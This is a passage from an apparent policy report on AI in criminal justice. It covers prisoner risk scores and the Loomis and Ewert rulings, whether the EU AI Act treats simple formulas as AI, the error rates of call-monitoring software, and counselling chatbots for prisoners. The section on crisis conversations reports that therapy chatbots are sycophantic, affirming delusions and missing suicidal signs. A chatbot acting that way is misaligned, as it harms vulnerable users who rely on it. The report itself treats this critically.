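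- the developer has refused to disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
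- COMPAS was meant for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings call for caution but don't give the size or direction of the possible error in a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants cannot tell whether to lower a score of 8 to 7, to 4, or not at all.

The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, which looks like the use the court prohibited. The court upheld the sentence because the judge later said he would have imposed it without COMPAS, and it concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. A defendant can hardly disprove such a statement. In the Dane County trial, researchers could detect the printout's influence on a judge only by comparing hundreds of cases, which a judge looking back on one sentence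 cannot do.

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts and covers only sentencing. The judges remarked that due process protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine prison decisions. Parole is a clear example, because the US Supreme Court held in 1979 that prisoners have no constitutional right to release before their sentence ends. *Loomis* therefore offers little help to prisoners in Louisiana, where the law makes a risk score decisive, which the Wisconsin court ruled out at sentencing.

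Legislatures can go further than the courts. A 2019 Idaho law entitles defendants to see all the data and calculations behind their own pretrial risk score, and prevents developers from withholding them as trade secrets. The law does not cover scores used in prison.

### The duty to check in *Ewert*

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences. From 2000 he complained that the prison service was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. He eventually challenged five, including a checklist for psychopathy and Static-99, a tool for sexual reoffending. Their developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service admitted it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to get an outside opinion but never did.

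*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) centered on a sentence in Canada's prison statute that requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant keeping correct records, and that a risk score can only predict well or badly, not be accurate or inaccurate. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments because a score is information about a prisoner, and experts on both sides had treated its accuracy as something researchers could test.

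Ewert had to show that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to check them, but he did not have to prove them wrong. The service had studied other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it could hardly claim that such research was impossible. The majority also relied on a provision requiring prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to Indigenous people's needs. To keep using the five tools, the service had at least to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners.

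Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he lacked the evidence they required. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. His own expert said that the cultural bias might be small and tolerable or profound and intolerable. To prove discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The service was in the best position to produce that evidence but had not done the research. The statutory duty is therefore more useful to a prisoner than the constitution, because it requires the institution that uses the score to check it.

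Two of the nine judges dissented on the statute. They read "information" as facts such as age, criminal record and conduct in prison, and thought Ewert should have challenged particular decisions instead. The majority declared that the service had broken the law, but this did not cancel any decision about Ewert. He would have had to start new proceedings to overturn a security level or a parole refusal.

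### Canada since the ruling

The prison service has commissioned and published research since 2018, but by 2024 it had no validated tool designed for Indigenous prisoners and no timetable for producing one. Olver and colleagues, academics it commissioned, reviewed 91 studies of 22 risk tools. Most tools met the minimum standard for predicting reoffending, but most predicted it less well for Indigenous people than for others. Two of the service's own tools were among the weakest for Indigenous people.

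Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, written in response to the ruling, finds enough evidence to justify using Static-99R, the revised version of Static-99, to predict sexual reoffending by Indigenous people. It does not find enough evidence to justify using a related tool, Static-2002R, for this purpose.

The review by Olver and colleagues did not cover the Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the tools in Ewert's case. The Correctional Service of Canada tested the scale separately and reported in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) that it "continues to hold predictive validity" for these men. The scale could still be too harsh, as critics complain. If it gave every Indigenous man ten points too many, it would still rank them in the right order but send more of them to maximum security.

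Checking a tool could also show that it underestimates risk. The Supreme Court of Canada noted that an unsuitable tool might do this, and in US federal prisons PATTERN underestimates risk for Native American men relative to white men. A duty to be accurate might therefore raise some prisoners' scores.

According to Indigenous Watchdog's summary of a Globe and Mail report, a class action in federal court on behalf of tens of thousands of prisoners alleges that the Custody Rating Scale is systemically biased.

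### High-risk and banned uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the chance that a person will offend or reoffend, when police, prisons, probation services or other criminal law enforcement bodies do it. Software that predicts assaults in prison would probably count, since assault is a crime, but software that predicts only breaches of prison rules might not.

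Developers and users of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is more than Loomis received, but it doesn't include a right to see the formula. Developers of risk tools may certify their own compliance, which is a weakness, given that the Dutch probation service missed OxRec's faults in its own tests for seven years.

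Since February 2025 the Act has also banned the use of AI in the EU to predict, solely from profiling, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about criminal activity. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thought OxRec at first sight fitted the definition of a banned system, but classed it as high-risk because a probation officer makes the final assessment, which does not rest solely on profiling.

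OxRec's legality depends on officers using their own judgement, but their training encouraged them to trust the score. If officers just copied the score, the case for exempting OxRec from the ban would be weak. A rule like Louisiana's might well be illegal in the EU if the tool counted as AI.

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. Public authorities have longer for systems they already use, and the inspectorate put the Dutch service's deadline for most requirements at 2 August 2030. An authority loses this extra time if it significantly changes a system's design after the requirements start. Retraining OxRec, as the inspectors recommend, could therefore bring the deadline forward.

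### Whether a simple formula is AI

The Dutch probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectors replied that adapting is optional, since the Act says an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. The definition does require a system to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. The inspectors found that OxRec does this because its developers used a statistical method, Cox regression, to derive the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners whose later offending was known. They called this supervised machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples with known outcomes.

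The inspectors reached the opposite conclusion about Static-99R and the service's two other tools for sexual offending, saying that people had devised the tools' rules. Static-99R's developers had also used data to find the traits most closely linked to reoffending, but then gave each trait whole-number points.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree that a tool need not keep learning to count as AI, and find the inspectors' case on OxRec convincing at first sight. They also note a counterargument, which is that in a Cox regression a person decides in advance which facts count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A more complex model, such as a neural network, can identify from the data that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group.

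Bijlsma and colleagues do not think this difference settles the matter. Computer scientists commonly describe naive Bayes, a method used in spam filters, as machine learning, although it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. They suggest that purpose is a better dividing line, with statistics mainly explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases. OxRec makes predictions, so this distinction favours the inspectors. But the inspectors rely heavily on non-binding European Commission guidelines, and a narrower reading of the Act is also defensible. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

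Bijlsma and colleagues are more critical of excluding Static-99R. The Act excludes systems that follow rules made entirely by people, but they think this exception was meant for simple operations such as sorting a customer database. If OxRec is AI, the reasons for excluding Static-99R are weak.

A broad definition of AI could turn the Act into a law on statistics, covering formulas that predict heart disease or whether students will drop out, while a narrow one would leave people unprotected in a field that the Act expressly calls high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues do not choose between them, because they cannot foresee the effects in other fields. For prisoners, the broad definition makes more sense, because the harm from a wrong score doesn't depend on how its developer found the weights. The distinction can also be arbitrary. A computer chose the weights for the points list that Singh and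 Castillo tested for Catalonia, so the inspectors' reasoning would make it AI, but a nearly identical list with weights chosen by a committee would not count. Even under the broad definition, a form that staff complete on paper would fall outside the Act, which covers only machine-based systems.

Data protection and equality rules protect people whether or not a tool counts as AI, but the Dutch probation service failed to follow them. That failure suggests that a wider definition of AI would help only if someone enforced the rules that depend on it.

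### European guidance and US rules on AI

In October 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. It covers scoring, monitoring and contact with prisoners. It advises that AI should assist staff and not replace them, because human contact is central to changing offenders' behaviour. When a decision based on AI may affect a person's rights, that person should be able to get a human review and make an effective complaint. Prisons should use AI for security and monitoring only where strictly necessary and proportionate, and should avoid harming the privacy and well-being of prisoners and staff. The recommendation is not binding, and a prisoner cannot sue a government simply for ignoring it.

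In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and can grant themselves waivers. The instruction applies to federal government AI in general, including at the Federal Bureau of Prisons, but not to state prisons, which hold most American prisoners. It gives prisoners no right they can enforce in court.

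## AI that monitors prisoners' calls and messages

The Council of Europe advises prisons to use AI for monitoring only where it is strictly necessary and proportionate. A prison applying that test to software that monitors phone calls would need to know how many crimes the software catches and how many harmless calls it flags. The companies that sell it advertise individual successes but, as far as is publicly known, have not released error rates.

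### From a recording to an alert

A US prisoner normally makes a call by entering a personal identification number, or PIN, and the phone company records the conversation. Verus, a product of LEO Technologies in Austin, Texas, which also calls itself LeoTech, works on recordings of this kind. According to LeoTech's *Verus AI*, the company's product page, the sequence is roughly this:

1. Verus copies calls and messages automatically from the prison's phone and messaging systems, including those run by Securus and its competitors.
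2. Amazon Transcribe, a general-purpose speech-recognition service, turns the audio into text, and other software translates foreign languages.
3. Verus searches the text for a list of key terms and slang. A second tool suggests similar words, including misspellings, and language models summarise calls and look for coded talk.
4. The software maps who talks to whom. It can also add details about the person receiving the call from CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database.
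5. An investigator reviews the alerts and decides what to do.

A word list is easy to understand but crude. If "package" is on the list, the software flags both a smuggler and a mother who has posted a birthday present. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart, but finding out why the model flagged a call is harder.

Securus began training its own models on prisoners' calls in 2023 and built one from seven years of calls in Texas prisons, MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* relays that account. Securus has also been piloting a broader model in places it refuses to name. The models can analyse video calls, texts and emails as well as phone calls, and staff decide whether to act on what they flag. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said the aim was to detect crimes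 while people were still contemplating them.

Training a model to monitor calls is harder than building a risk score. A risk-assessment tool is trained on records of who was later arrested, but call recordings aren't labeled with whether the speakers went on to commit a crime. Someone has to label them, and the obvious examples of criminal talk are the calls that investigators acted on. A model trained on those calls would learn to flag what investigators noticed in the past, and would copy any habit they had of listening to some prisoners more than others.

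### Identifying the speaker

Phone systems attribute each call to the owner of the PIN, but prisoners share, trade and steal PINs or force others to hand them over. LEO Technologies announced Verus Voice AI on 27 July 2026 to deal with this. The tool builds voice profiles from monitored calls and alerts investigators when a speaker does not seem to match the PIN (Biometric Update, *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*). The company says qualified staff must review a finding before anyone acts on it. Without that review, a wrong match could affect a prisoner's housing or lead to a disciplinary or criminal case.

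*New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) notes that LEO's product page advertises more than PIN checks. The page invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search for it across all conversations, and to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

Searching all calls for one person's voice produces a much higher share of false alerts than checking whether callers are using their own PINs. Suppose prisoners make a million calls, 50,000 of them on someone else's PIN, and the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It gives 45,000 correct alerts and 9,500 false ones, so more than four in five are right. Now suppose an investigator uses software with the same error rates to find one man who made 50 of the million calls. It flags 45 of his calls and about 10,000 made by other people.

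Even a correct alert that someone has used another prisoner's PIN doesn't show who is at fault. The owner may have sold the PIN, or another prisoner may have threatened him to get it.

Monitoring also covers people outside prison. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies about software to build voice profiles of detainees and the people who answered their calls, using millions of archived calls. When a company asked how long the agency would keep the profiles, the agency replied in October 2026 that it had not specified a period. The agency was still gathering information and had not chosen a product.

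On 31 July 2026 LEO launched Verus ION, which combines calls, voices and camera footage with other prison data. LEO Technologies (2026) lists incident reports, visitor logs, medical records and staff schedules among the sources that investigators now have to piece together by hand. Combining records can expose an error, for example if a camera shows a man in the yard during a call the software attributed to him. But if the software attributes a threatening call to the wrong man and then links him to a gang because of that call, an investigator sees two warnings based on one mistake.

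### The case for listening

Prisons have serious reasons to monitor calls. Cartwright reports that, according to figures Michigan cites, assaults on US prison staff rose 77% between 2019 and 2024, and assaults between prisoners rose 54%. Staff cannot listen to every call. Listening to a million 15-minute calls would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time for a year.

The New Orleans jail has both problems. Axios' *Sheriff Woodfork pledges jail turnaround* (2026) describes how Sheriff Michelle Woodfork put on a uniform one night to cover a staffing gap. According to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026), she signed a contract in August with Bancroft Global for AI that will listen to prisoners' calls. Ten people had escaped from the jail the year before. Woodfork wants information about criminal networks and about deputies who smuggle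 contraband into the jail. The second aim is a good reason to use software, because a corrupt deputy has a reason to ignore a call about himself.

Some calls reveal serious crimes. An older ABA Journal report, *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls*, describes two cases. In Suffolk County, New York, the software flagged a man who said he would kill the judge and prosecutor in his case after his release. LEO supplied the partial transcript of that call. In Jefferson County, Alabama, a prisoner complained on the phone that a trafficking victim was too far away for him to control, and police arrested her handler at a hotel. These cases show that people incriminate themselves on lines they know are recorded, but not how many alerts turned up no crime or whether police would have found these crimes anyway.

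Software can also find patterns that listeners miss. New Scientist's *Prisoners’ code word caught by software that eavesdrops on calls*, also an older report, describes prisoners who could call only a few agreed numbers and kept asking friends or parents for a "three-way", meaning that the friend should dial a third person into the call. Staff had not noticed the code until software from the company Intelligent Voice went through the recordings. Investigators only had to work out what an oddly common phrase meant, so the discovery did not depend on judging any individual call correctly.

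Smuggled phones are a harder problem because monitoring software can't capture calls that don't pass through the prison's phone system. Hindustan Times' *How Inmates With Contraband Phones Are Scamming Families Across America* (2026) reports that a surprising number of fraudulent calls come from inside American prisons. *Georgia prison inmates charged in $1 million jury duty scam* (Marocco and Boyer, 2026) reports that three men faced federal charges in November 2026 over a fraud aimed at people in north Texas. Two were Georgia prisoners using contraband phones. Monitoring may help staff catch people arranging to smuggle phones in. But prisoners who plan crimes carefully are the most likely to avoid the monitored line, so the calls it records come disproportionately from the careless and from people talking to their families.

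The staffing argument also extends beyond monitoring calls. In The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025), Delinia Lewis, associate warden of a women's prison in Chino, California, said the state was losing staff at a record rate. She hopes for AI-driven robots that hand out medicine and search packages, though she said the state's budget made advanced AI hard to buy.

### Who has tested the software

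Most public information about these tools comes from the companies or from reporters. LEO advertises on its product page that Verus makes investigations ten times faster, but the page gives no error rate for transcription, flagging or speaker identification. Reporters have done more to describe the risks. They found that at least three states used Verus to search calls for mentions of coronavirus during the pandemic, and that Securus would not say where it was testing its newer model, but neither finding measures how often the software is right.

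No independent test of Verus, Securus's models or the New Orleans system appears to be public. Some years ago a US House panel asked the Justice Department to study AI on prison calls, according to IAPP's *DOJ to study use of AI in analyzing prison phone calls*. Prisoners' advocates and families had raised concerns about accuracy and bias. Supporters replied that the technology helps the police and doesn't target any race or gender. But a system can make more mistakes about one group even if nobody targets that group, as the COMPAS and PATTERN audits found.

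Risk scores have a far longer record than AI call monitoring, with published follow-up figures going back to Burgess's tables of 1928. Outsiders could test even COMPAS, whose formula is secret, because reporters obtained both the scores and the defendants' later charges. Outsiders cannot test call monitoring this way while the companies and prisons keep the recordings, alerts and investigation results to themselves. When LEO launched Verus ION, its head of AI said that other AI models do not understand prisons because there is practically no public data to train them on. Outside researchers need the same data to test LEO's claims.

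### Searching for rare calls

Without published error rates, an invented example has to show how accurate such software would need to be. Suppose that 100 of a million calls concern a planned crime. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct alerts: 90% of 100 = 90
- false alerts: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alerts that are correct: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

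More than 99% of alerts are false, even though the detector is very good. If prisoners automatically lost phone privileges after an alert, they would be punished for 111 harmless calls for every call flagged correctly.

Staff could instead use the detector only to rank calls, and listen to as many as they have time for, starting at the top. If the detector's scores for harmless calls and for criminal calls follow bell curves of the same width, the detector above has an AUC of about 0.995, and the table shows roughly what staff would hear.

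| Calls staff listen to | Planned crimes heard | Harmless calls heard | Share that concern a crime | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,089 alerts | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,522 hours |
| Top 2,000 | 76 | 1,924 | 4% | 500 hours |
| Top 500 | 61 | 439 | 12% | 125 hours |
| Top 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 25 hours |
| 500 at random | 0.05 | 500 | 0.01% | 125 hours |

The same detector is useful for ranking calls. In three weeks, one person could listen to the 500 highest-ranked calls and hear about 61 of the 100 planned crimes, whereas 500 calls chosen at random would probably reveal none. The listener would still miss the other 39 and would hear 439 private conversations that reveal no planned crime.

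The benefit depends heavily on how well the detector ranks calls. PATTERN's general scale for men has an AUC of about 0.78, and a detector that ranked calls only that well would put one or two of the 100 planned crimes in its top 500. The bell curves may also fit real calls badly at the top of the list, where a man describing a film or joking with his brother could outscore a smuggler who speaks carefully.

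Ranking also relies on the listener to reject false alarms. Suppose an investigator recognises every real plan but mistakes 5% of harmless calls for criminal ones. If she hears all 10,089 alerts, she correctly suspects 90 people and wrongly suspects about 500. If she hears only the top 500, she correctly suspects 61 and wrongly suspects about 22. A reviewer who knows the software flagged a call may also be more likely to hear something suspicious in it. In Green and Chen's experiment, volunteers could not tell when to deviate from a score, so a promise of human review is not enough evidence that the review works.

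Prisons could easily publish part of the missing evidence. Investigators already decide what to do about each alert, so a prison could report how many alerts they dismissed. Missed crimes are harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 calls would contain about one planned crime in this example. A tester could instead have volunteers make scripted calls in several dialects over the prison's own phone lines and count how many the software flags.

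### Misheard words

Every step after transcription depends on the transcript. On its page, LeoTech promises accurate text across languages and dialects. The best-known test of such claims, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020) by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, ran systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. On average, the systems made about 19 errors for every 100 words spoken by white people and 35 for every 100 spoken by Black people. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so today's error rates are probably much lower. But prison calls are harder to transcribe than interviews, because ordinary phone lines cut off the higher frequencies that help distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f", and prisoners often call from noisy rooms.

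Small error rates matter when the software searches so much speech. A 15-minute conversation contains roughly 2,250 words. If the software mistakes just one word in 10,000 for a word on its list, such as "gum" for "gun", about 20% of calls will contain at least one false hit, or about 200,000 in every million calls. If it makes half as many mistakes with another dialect, about 11% of those speakers' calls will contain at least one. The software can also miss real plans, because it raises no alert when it mishears a listed word.

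A language model can sometimes repair a garbled sentence from its context, but it may also supply a plausible meaning the speaker never intended. An investigator cannot catch this error from a summary alone and has to listen to the recording, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

Translation adds another source of error. *ФСИН предложила новый порядок звонков по телефону для заключенных в колониях* ("Prison service proposes new procedure for phone calls by prisoners in colonies") (Mamonova, 2026) describes a draft order that Russia's prison service published in October 2026. The order would let staff use translations of automatic transcripts to check calls in foreign languages, where the equipment allows. The service now brings in an interpreter if none of its staff know the language, according to Kommersant's *ФСИН предложила изменить правила общения осужденных с родственниками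 по телефону* ("Prison service proposes changing the rules on prisoners' phone calls with relatives") (2026). Prisoners in penal colonies get only 12 calls of 15 minutes a year, so a prisoner who lost a call because of a bad translation would lose a twelfth of the year's allowance. Having so few calls to check also weakens the argument that staff need automation to keep up with them.

A separate proposal for the Russian service would have AI assess more than the words prisoners say. Radio Svoboda's *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых* ("Proposal for the prison service to use AI to analyse prisoners' conversations") reports that algorithms would look for signs of aggression. LEO similarly says its voice software can detect how intense or distressed a speaker is and how imminent a danger may be. An investigator can replay a recording to check whether someone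 said "gun", but the recording can't confirm that a man who sounds angry on the phone to his wife is about to attack his cellmate. A prison could test such predictions the way researchers test risk scores, by counting how many people flagged as aggressive later attacked someone.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on how staff respond. LEO advertises Verus as a way to notice suicidal prisoners. Many false alarms are tolerable if staff send a nurse to the cell to talk. But if staff put the prisoner in isolation under constant watch, false alarms do harm, and prisoners will learn not to mention despair to their families.

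### Recorded lawyer calls

Prisoners' conversations with their lawyers are confidential, and LEO says Verus analyses only communications that are not privileged. But Verus gets its recordings from the phone company, so a lawyer's call is excluded only if the phone system has already excluded it. The Marshall Project reported in 2025 that over the previous five years lawsuits in several states had accused Securus of recording privileged calls. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denied recording protected calls on purpose.

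AI makes such a mistake more serious. Before, a defendant's call with a lawyer that the company recorded by accident would probably have gone unheard among thousands of others. Software that transcribes everything makes the call searchable and is unusually likely to flag it. LEO lists confessions, accomplices, witnesses and the location of evidence among the things Verus looks for, and defendants discuss these with their lawyers.

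If one in 10,000 of the million calls in the earlier example were a lawyer's call recorded by mistake, there would be as many of these calls as planned crimes, and the detector could easily rank them just as high. An investigator would hear part of the defence before realising what the call was. Any privileged calls among the seven years of Texas recordings could also have become training data for Securus's model. A company can reduce the risk by matching every number against a current list of lawyers before transcribing anything, but that won't protect a client whose lawyer has just changed numbers.

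### Who pays for monitoring

Families who answer prisoners' calls may end up paying for the monitoring. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, adopted lower price caps for prison calls, including 6 cents a minute in state prisons. It postponed them in June 2025, and that October it voted to raise the caps by as much as 83%, bringing the state prison cap to 11 cents. Prison Phone Justice reported that the revised rules also let companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring calls. The new caps had not yet taken effect at the time of its report. At the cap, a 15-minute call every day for a month would cost $49.50 instead of $27, although only part of the increase would pay for monitoring.

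Families have no say in which software a prison buys and no way to find out whether it works. A government that pays from its own budget has more reason to check, though a jail that cannot recover the cost of monitoring might offer fewer calls. New York City extended its Securus contract for the first half of 2026 at a cost of up to $3.94 million and, according to Hoodline (2026), cited the need to keep monitoring tools for contraband and criminal investigations. Ohio lawmakers budgeted $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse all prisoners' calls, which is less than $25 for each of the state's more than 40,000 prisoners. LEO cost $500 to $600 a year per prisoner, according to the older ABA Journal report.

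AI monitoring in jails also affects people who have not been convicted. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, told ABC News that most people in jail are awaiting trial and face this surveillance because they can't afford bail. A richer defendant on the same charge can go home and talk on an unmonitored phone.

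## AI that counsels prisoners

ViaPath, one of the companies that carry American prisoners' phone calls, now offers some prisoners a chatbot. Other organisations are building similar tools for prison tablets and probation apps. A prisoner may tell a chatbot things he would never say on a monitored call to his family. Speaking more openly may help him, but it also puts him at greater risk if somebody else reads the conversation.

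*The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, Julian Adler's October 2026 brief for the Center for Justice Innovation, warns that reliance on AI therapy tools is growing faster than the standards for them. It proposes standards for the agencies that buy the tools, the companies that build them and the clinicians who already do this work. Adler thinks it is more important that users can question what a machine tells them and know who else is listening than that it understands them as well as a person can. Someone using a therapy app at home can check its advice online and read the privacy policy, but a prisoner can seldom do either.

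### The tools and who runs them

CJ Jones, a technology analyst, built the chatbot Nova for his father, who is in a Missouri prison. Jones used to look things up for him and realised that he was just pasting the questions into ChatGPT. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here's Why I Built an AI Chatbot* (2026), he describes setting Nova up so that his father could add it as a contact on his tablet. His father first tried it in 2024, and Jones now runs a company, Beyond Bars AI, that offers it to other prisoners.

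Jeshua Noel, a prisoner in Missouri, tested Nova for the Prison Journalism Project. Prisoners can reach it through Securus phones or messaging. A caller gives his name, state and prison number and gets ten free minutes a month, though he still pays for the phone call. A relative can pay $25 a month for 60 minutes, unlimited messages and a "family dashboard". Noel asked how to stop bottling up his feelings and got advice he found generic but helpful. He most valued "having someone listen without judgment". His time ran out while Nova was answering a question about bankruptcy. Jones says nobody should rely on Nova for legal or medical advice, but Noel first saw it advertised in the prison's law library.

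ViaPath's chatbot, ViaChat, is officially a careers guide that discusses a person's hobbies, education and past jobs and suggests work to look for. BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026) relays the company's figures from a pilot in a Kentucky jail, where 640 people started about 1,000 sessions a day. The jail's head said ViaChat also supports residents' emotional well-being, so people there may be using it for more than job advice. The session count indicates demand, but it doesn't measure whether anyone found work or felt better.

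Other tools are openly about mental health. *Human-Led Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Corrections* (Sharma, Monteiro and DeVries, 2026), presented at a conference in April, describes Hapi, an AI companion for mental health and release planning. Securus is putting structured courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) on its tablets, according to BriefGlance's *Digital Rehab* (2026). CBT teaches people to notice and change the patterns of thought behind their behaviour.

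A team at the University of Cincinnati won a federal grant to build a chatbot for people on parole across Ohio. The university's *UC-developed chatbot to help supervision officers, parolees* (2023) describes a tool that would handle scheduled check-ins, answer questions at any hour and ask screening questions to find out what a person needs.

### What human counsellors achieve in prison

The natural comparison for a counselling chatbot is what people achieve in the same job. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, pooled 29 randomised trials with 9,443 participants. The trials compared prisoners who took a psychological or educational programme with others who got the usual services, a place on a waiting list or some alternative. The pooled odds ratio for reoffending was 0.72. At that ratio, if 40 of every 100 prisoners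 would reoffend without a programme, about 32 would with one.

The effect shrank when Beaudry and colleagues left out trials with fewer than 50 people in the programme. The odds ratio rose to 0.87, or about 37 reoffenders instead of 40, with a plausible range from 31 to 43. Judging by the larger trials, then, the programmes may do nothing to reduce reoffending. Small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the published ones overstate the benefit. Beaudry and colleagues found no clear effect for CBT, which Securus is adding to its tablets.

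Therapeutic communities, where prisoners live together in a unit organised around treatment, did better, with an odds ratio of 0.64, though only two trials tested them. Both trials also offered voluntary services after release, and a chatbot can provide neither those services nor a shared unit.

The evidence on mental health is more encouraging. Yoon, Slade and Fazel (2017), in *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems*, pooled 37 randomised trials and found an average improvement of half a standard deviation. The average treated prisoner did better than about 69% of untreated ones, although results varied a lot between trials. A company's claim that its counselling chatbot relieves distress is therefore more plausible than a claim that it reduces reoffending, which would go beyond what the larger trials have found for human therapists.

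### Chatbot trials with the general public

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and the rest to a waiting list.

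Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and that users trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a human professional. The 51% is the change from users' own symptoms before the trial. After eight weeks, their scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points, but the scores of people on the waiting list had also fallen, by 4.2. About half of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot, though the other half is still a large effect for a therapy trial.

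A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it get no attention. In a small trial, Kuta and colleagues (2026) instead compared a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one. Users of the therapy chatbot did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences were not statistically significant. Either the specialist design adds little or the trial was too small and short to detect what it adds. The Dartmouth researchers also stood ready to step in if a participant expressed suicidal thoughts or Therabot gave a bad answer, so their result applies to a chatbot supervised by staff.

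Chatbots have done worse in crisis conversations. Adler (2026), in *Sympathy for the Robots*, reports that Stanford researchers tested several popular therapy chatbots in 2025 and found that they often failed to challenge delusions, missed clear signs of suicidal thinking and gave reassurance when a skilled counsellor would have intervened. One cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Agreement may comfort a homesick prisoner, but it is dangerous for one who believes that officers are poisoning his food. Developers can reduce sycophancy by training models on examples of respectful disagreement, and newer models may handle crises better than those of 2025.

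Trials the size of Therabot's can't establish that a chatbot is safe in a crisis. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one in 20 conversations with suicidal users, and a trial includes ten of these conversations. The researchers would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no failures.

### Why the results may not carry over to prisoners

No known published trial has tested a therapy chatbot with people in custody. Ihle and McGrath wrote in 2026 about an AI health app for childbearing women on probation, but people on probation live at home and can see their own doctor. There are several reasons to expect different results in prison.

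Therabot's participants answered an advertisement, had a smartphone, could type well enough to hold a conversation and could stop whenever they liked. Many prisoners read and write poorly. A chatbot that people talk to by phone, such as Nova, removes that obstacle, but it can get callers' words wrong, as call-monitoring software does.

Serious mental illness is also more common among prisoners. Adler cites estimates that it is four to seven times as common in US jails as in the general population. Pedrola-Pons, Ayad-Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Moderating effects of the effectiveness of psychological interventions for suicide behavior*, describe suicide as a major cause of death in prison. A prison chatbot would therefore have more of the conversations that chatbots handled worst in the Stanford test.

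The causes of distress may also be different in prison. Adler argues that chatbots tend to treat sleeplessness, panic or drug use as symptoms of a personal disorder, because their training data describe these problems that way, when the cause may be losing a home or a child. For a prisoner, the cause may be threats from a cellmate. A chatbot can suggest breathing exercises, but they won't help much with that, and it cannot move the prisoner to another cell.

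Finally, a dissatisfied user outside prison can try another app or a therapist, though many don't. Adler cites a 2026 poll in which 58% of Americans who had asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a human professional. A prisoner usually has only the chatbot his prison allows and may wait weeks for a clinician, so a weak tool can remain his only help.

### Where one confession can go

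The invented burglar from the points table near the start of this report illustrates dual loyalty, the conflict of serving both the prisoner and the institution that holds him. Two years into his sentence, he has 11 points and a medium rating, partly because he finished drug treatment. One night he tells a phone chatbot that he is using drugs again and sometimes hopes he won't wake up. This example uses only channels and rules that already exist in some prisons.

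His calls to Nova go over the prison's Securus line, so the phone system is the first place his words can end up. The kind of monitoring software used on family calls searches for both drug slang and signs of suicide. He has also given his prison number, so an investigator would know whose account it was.

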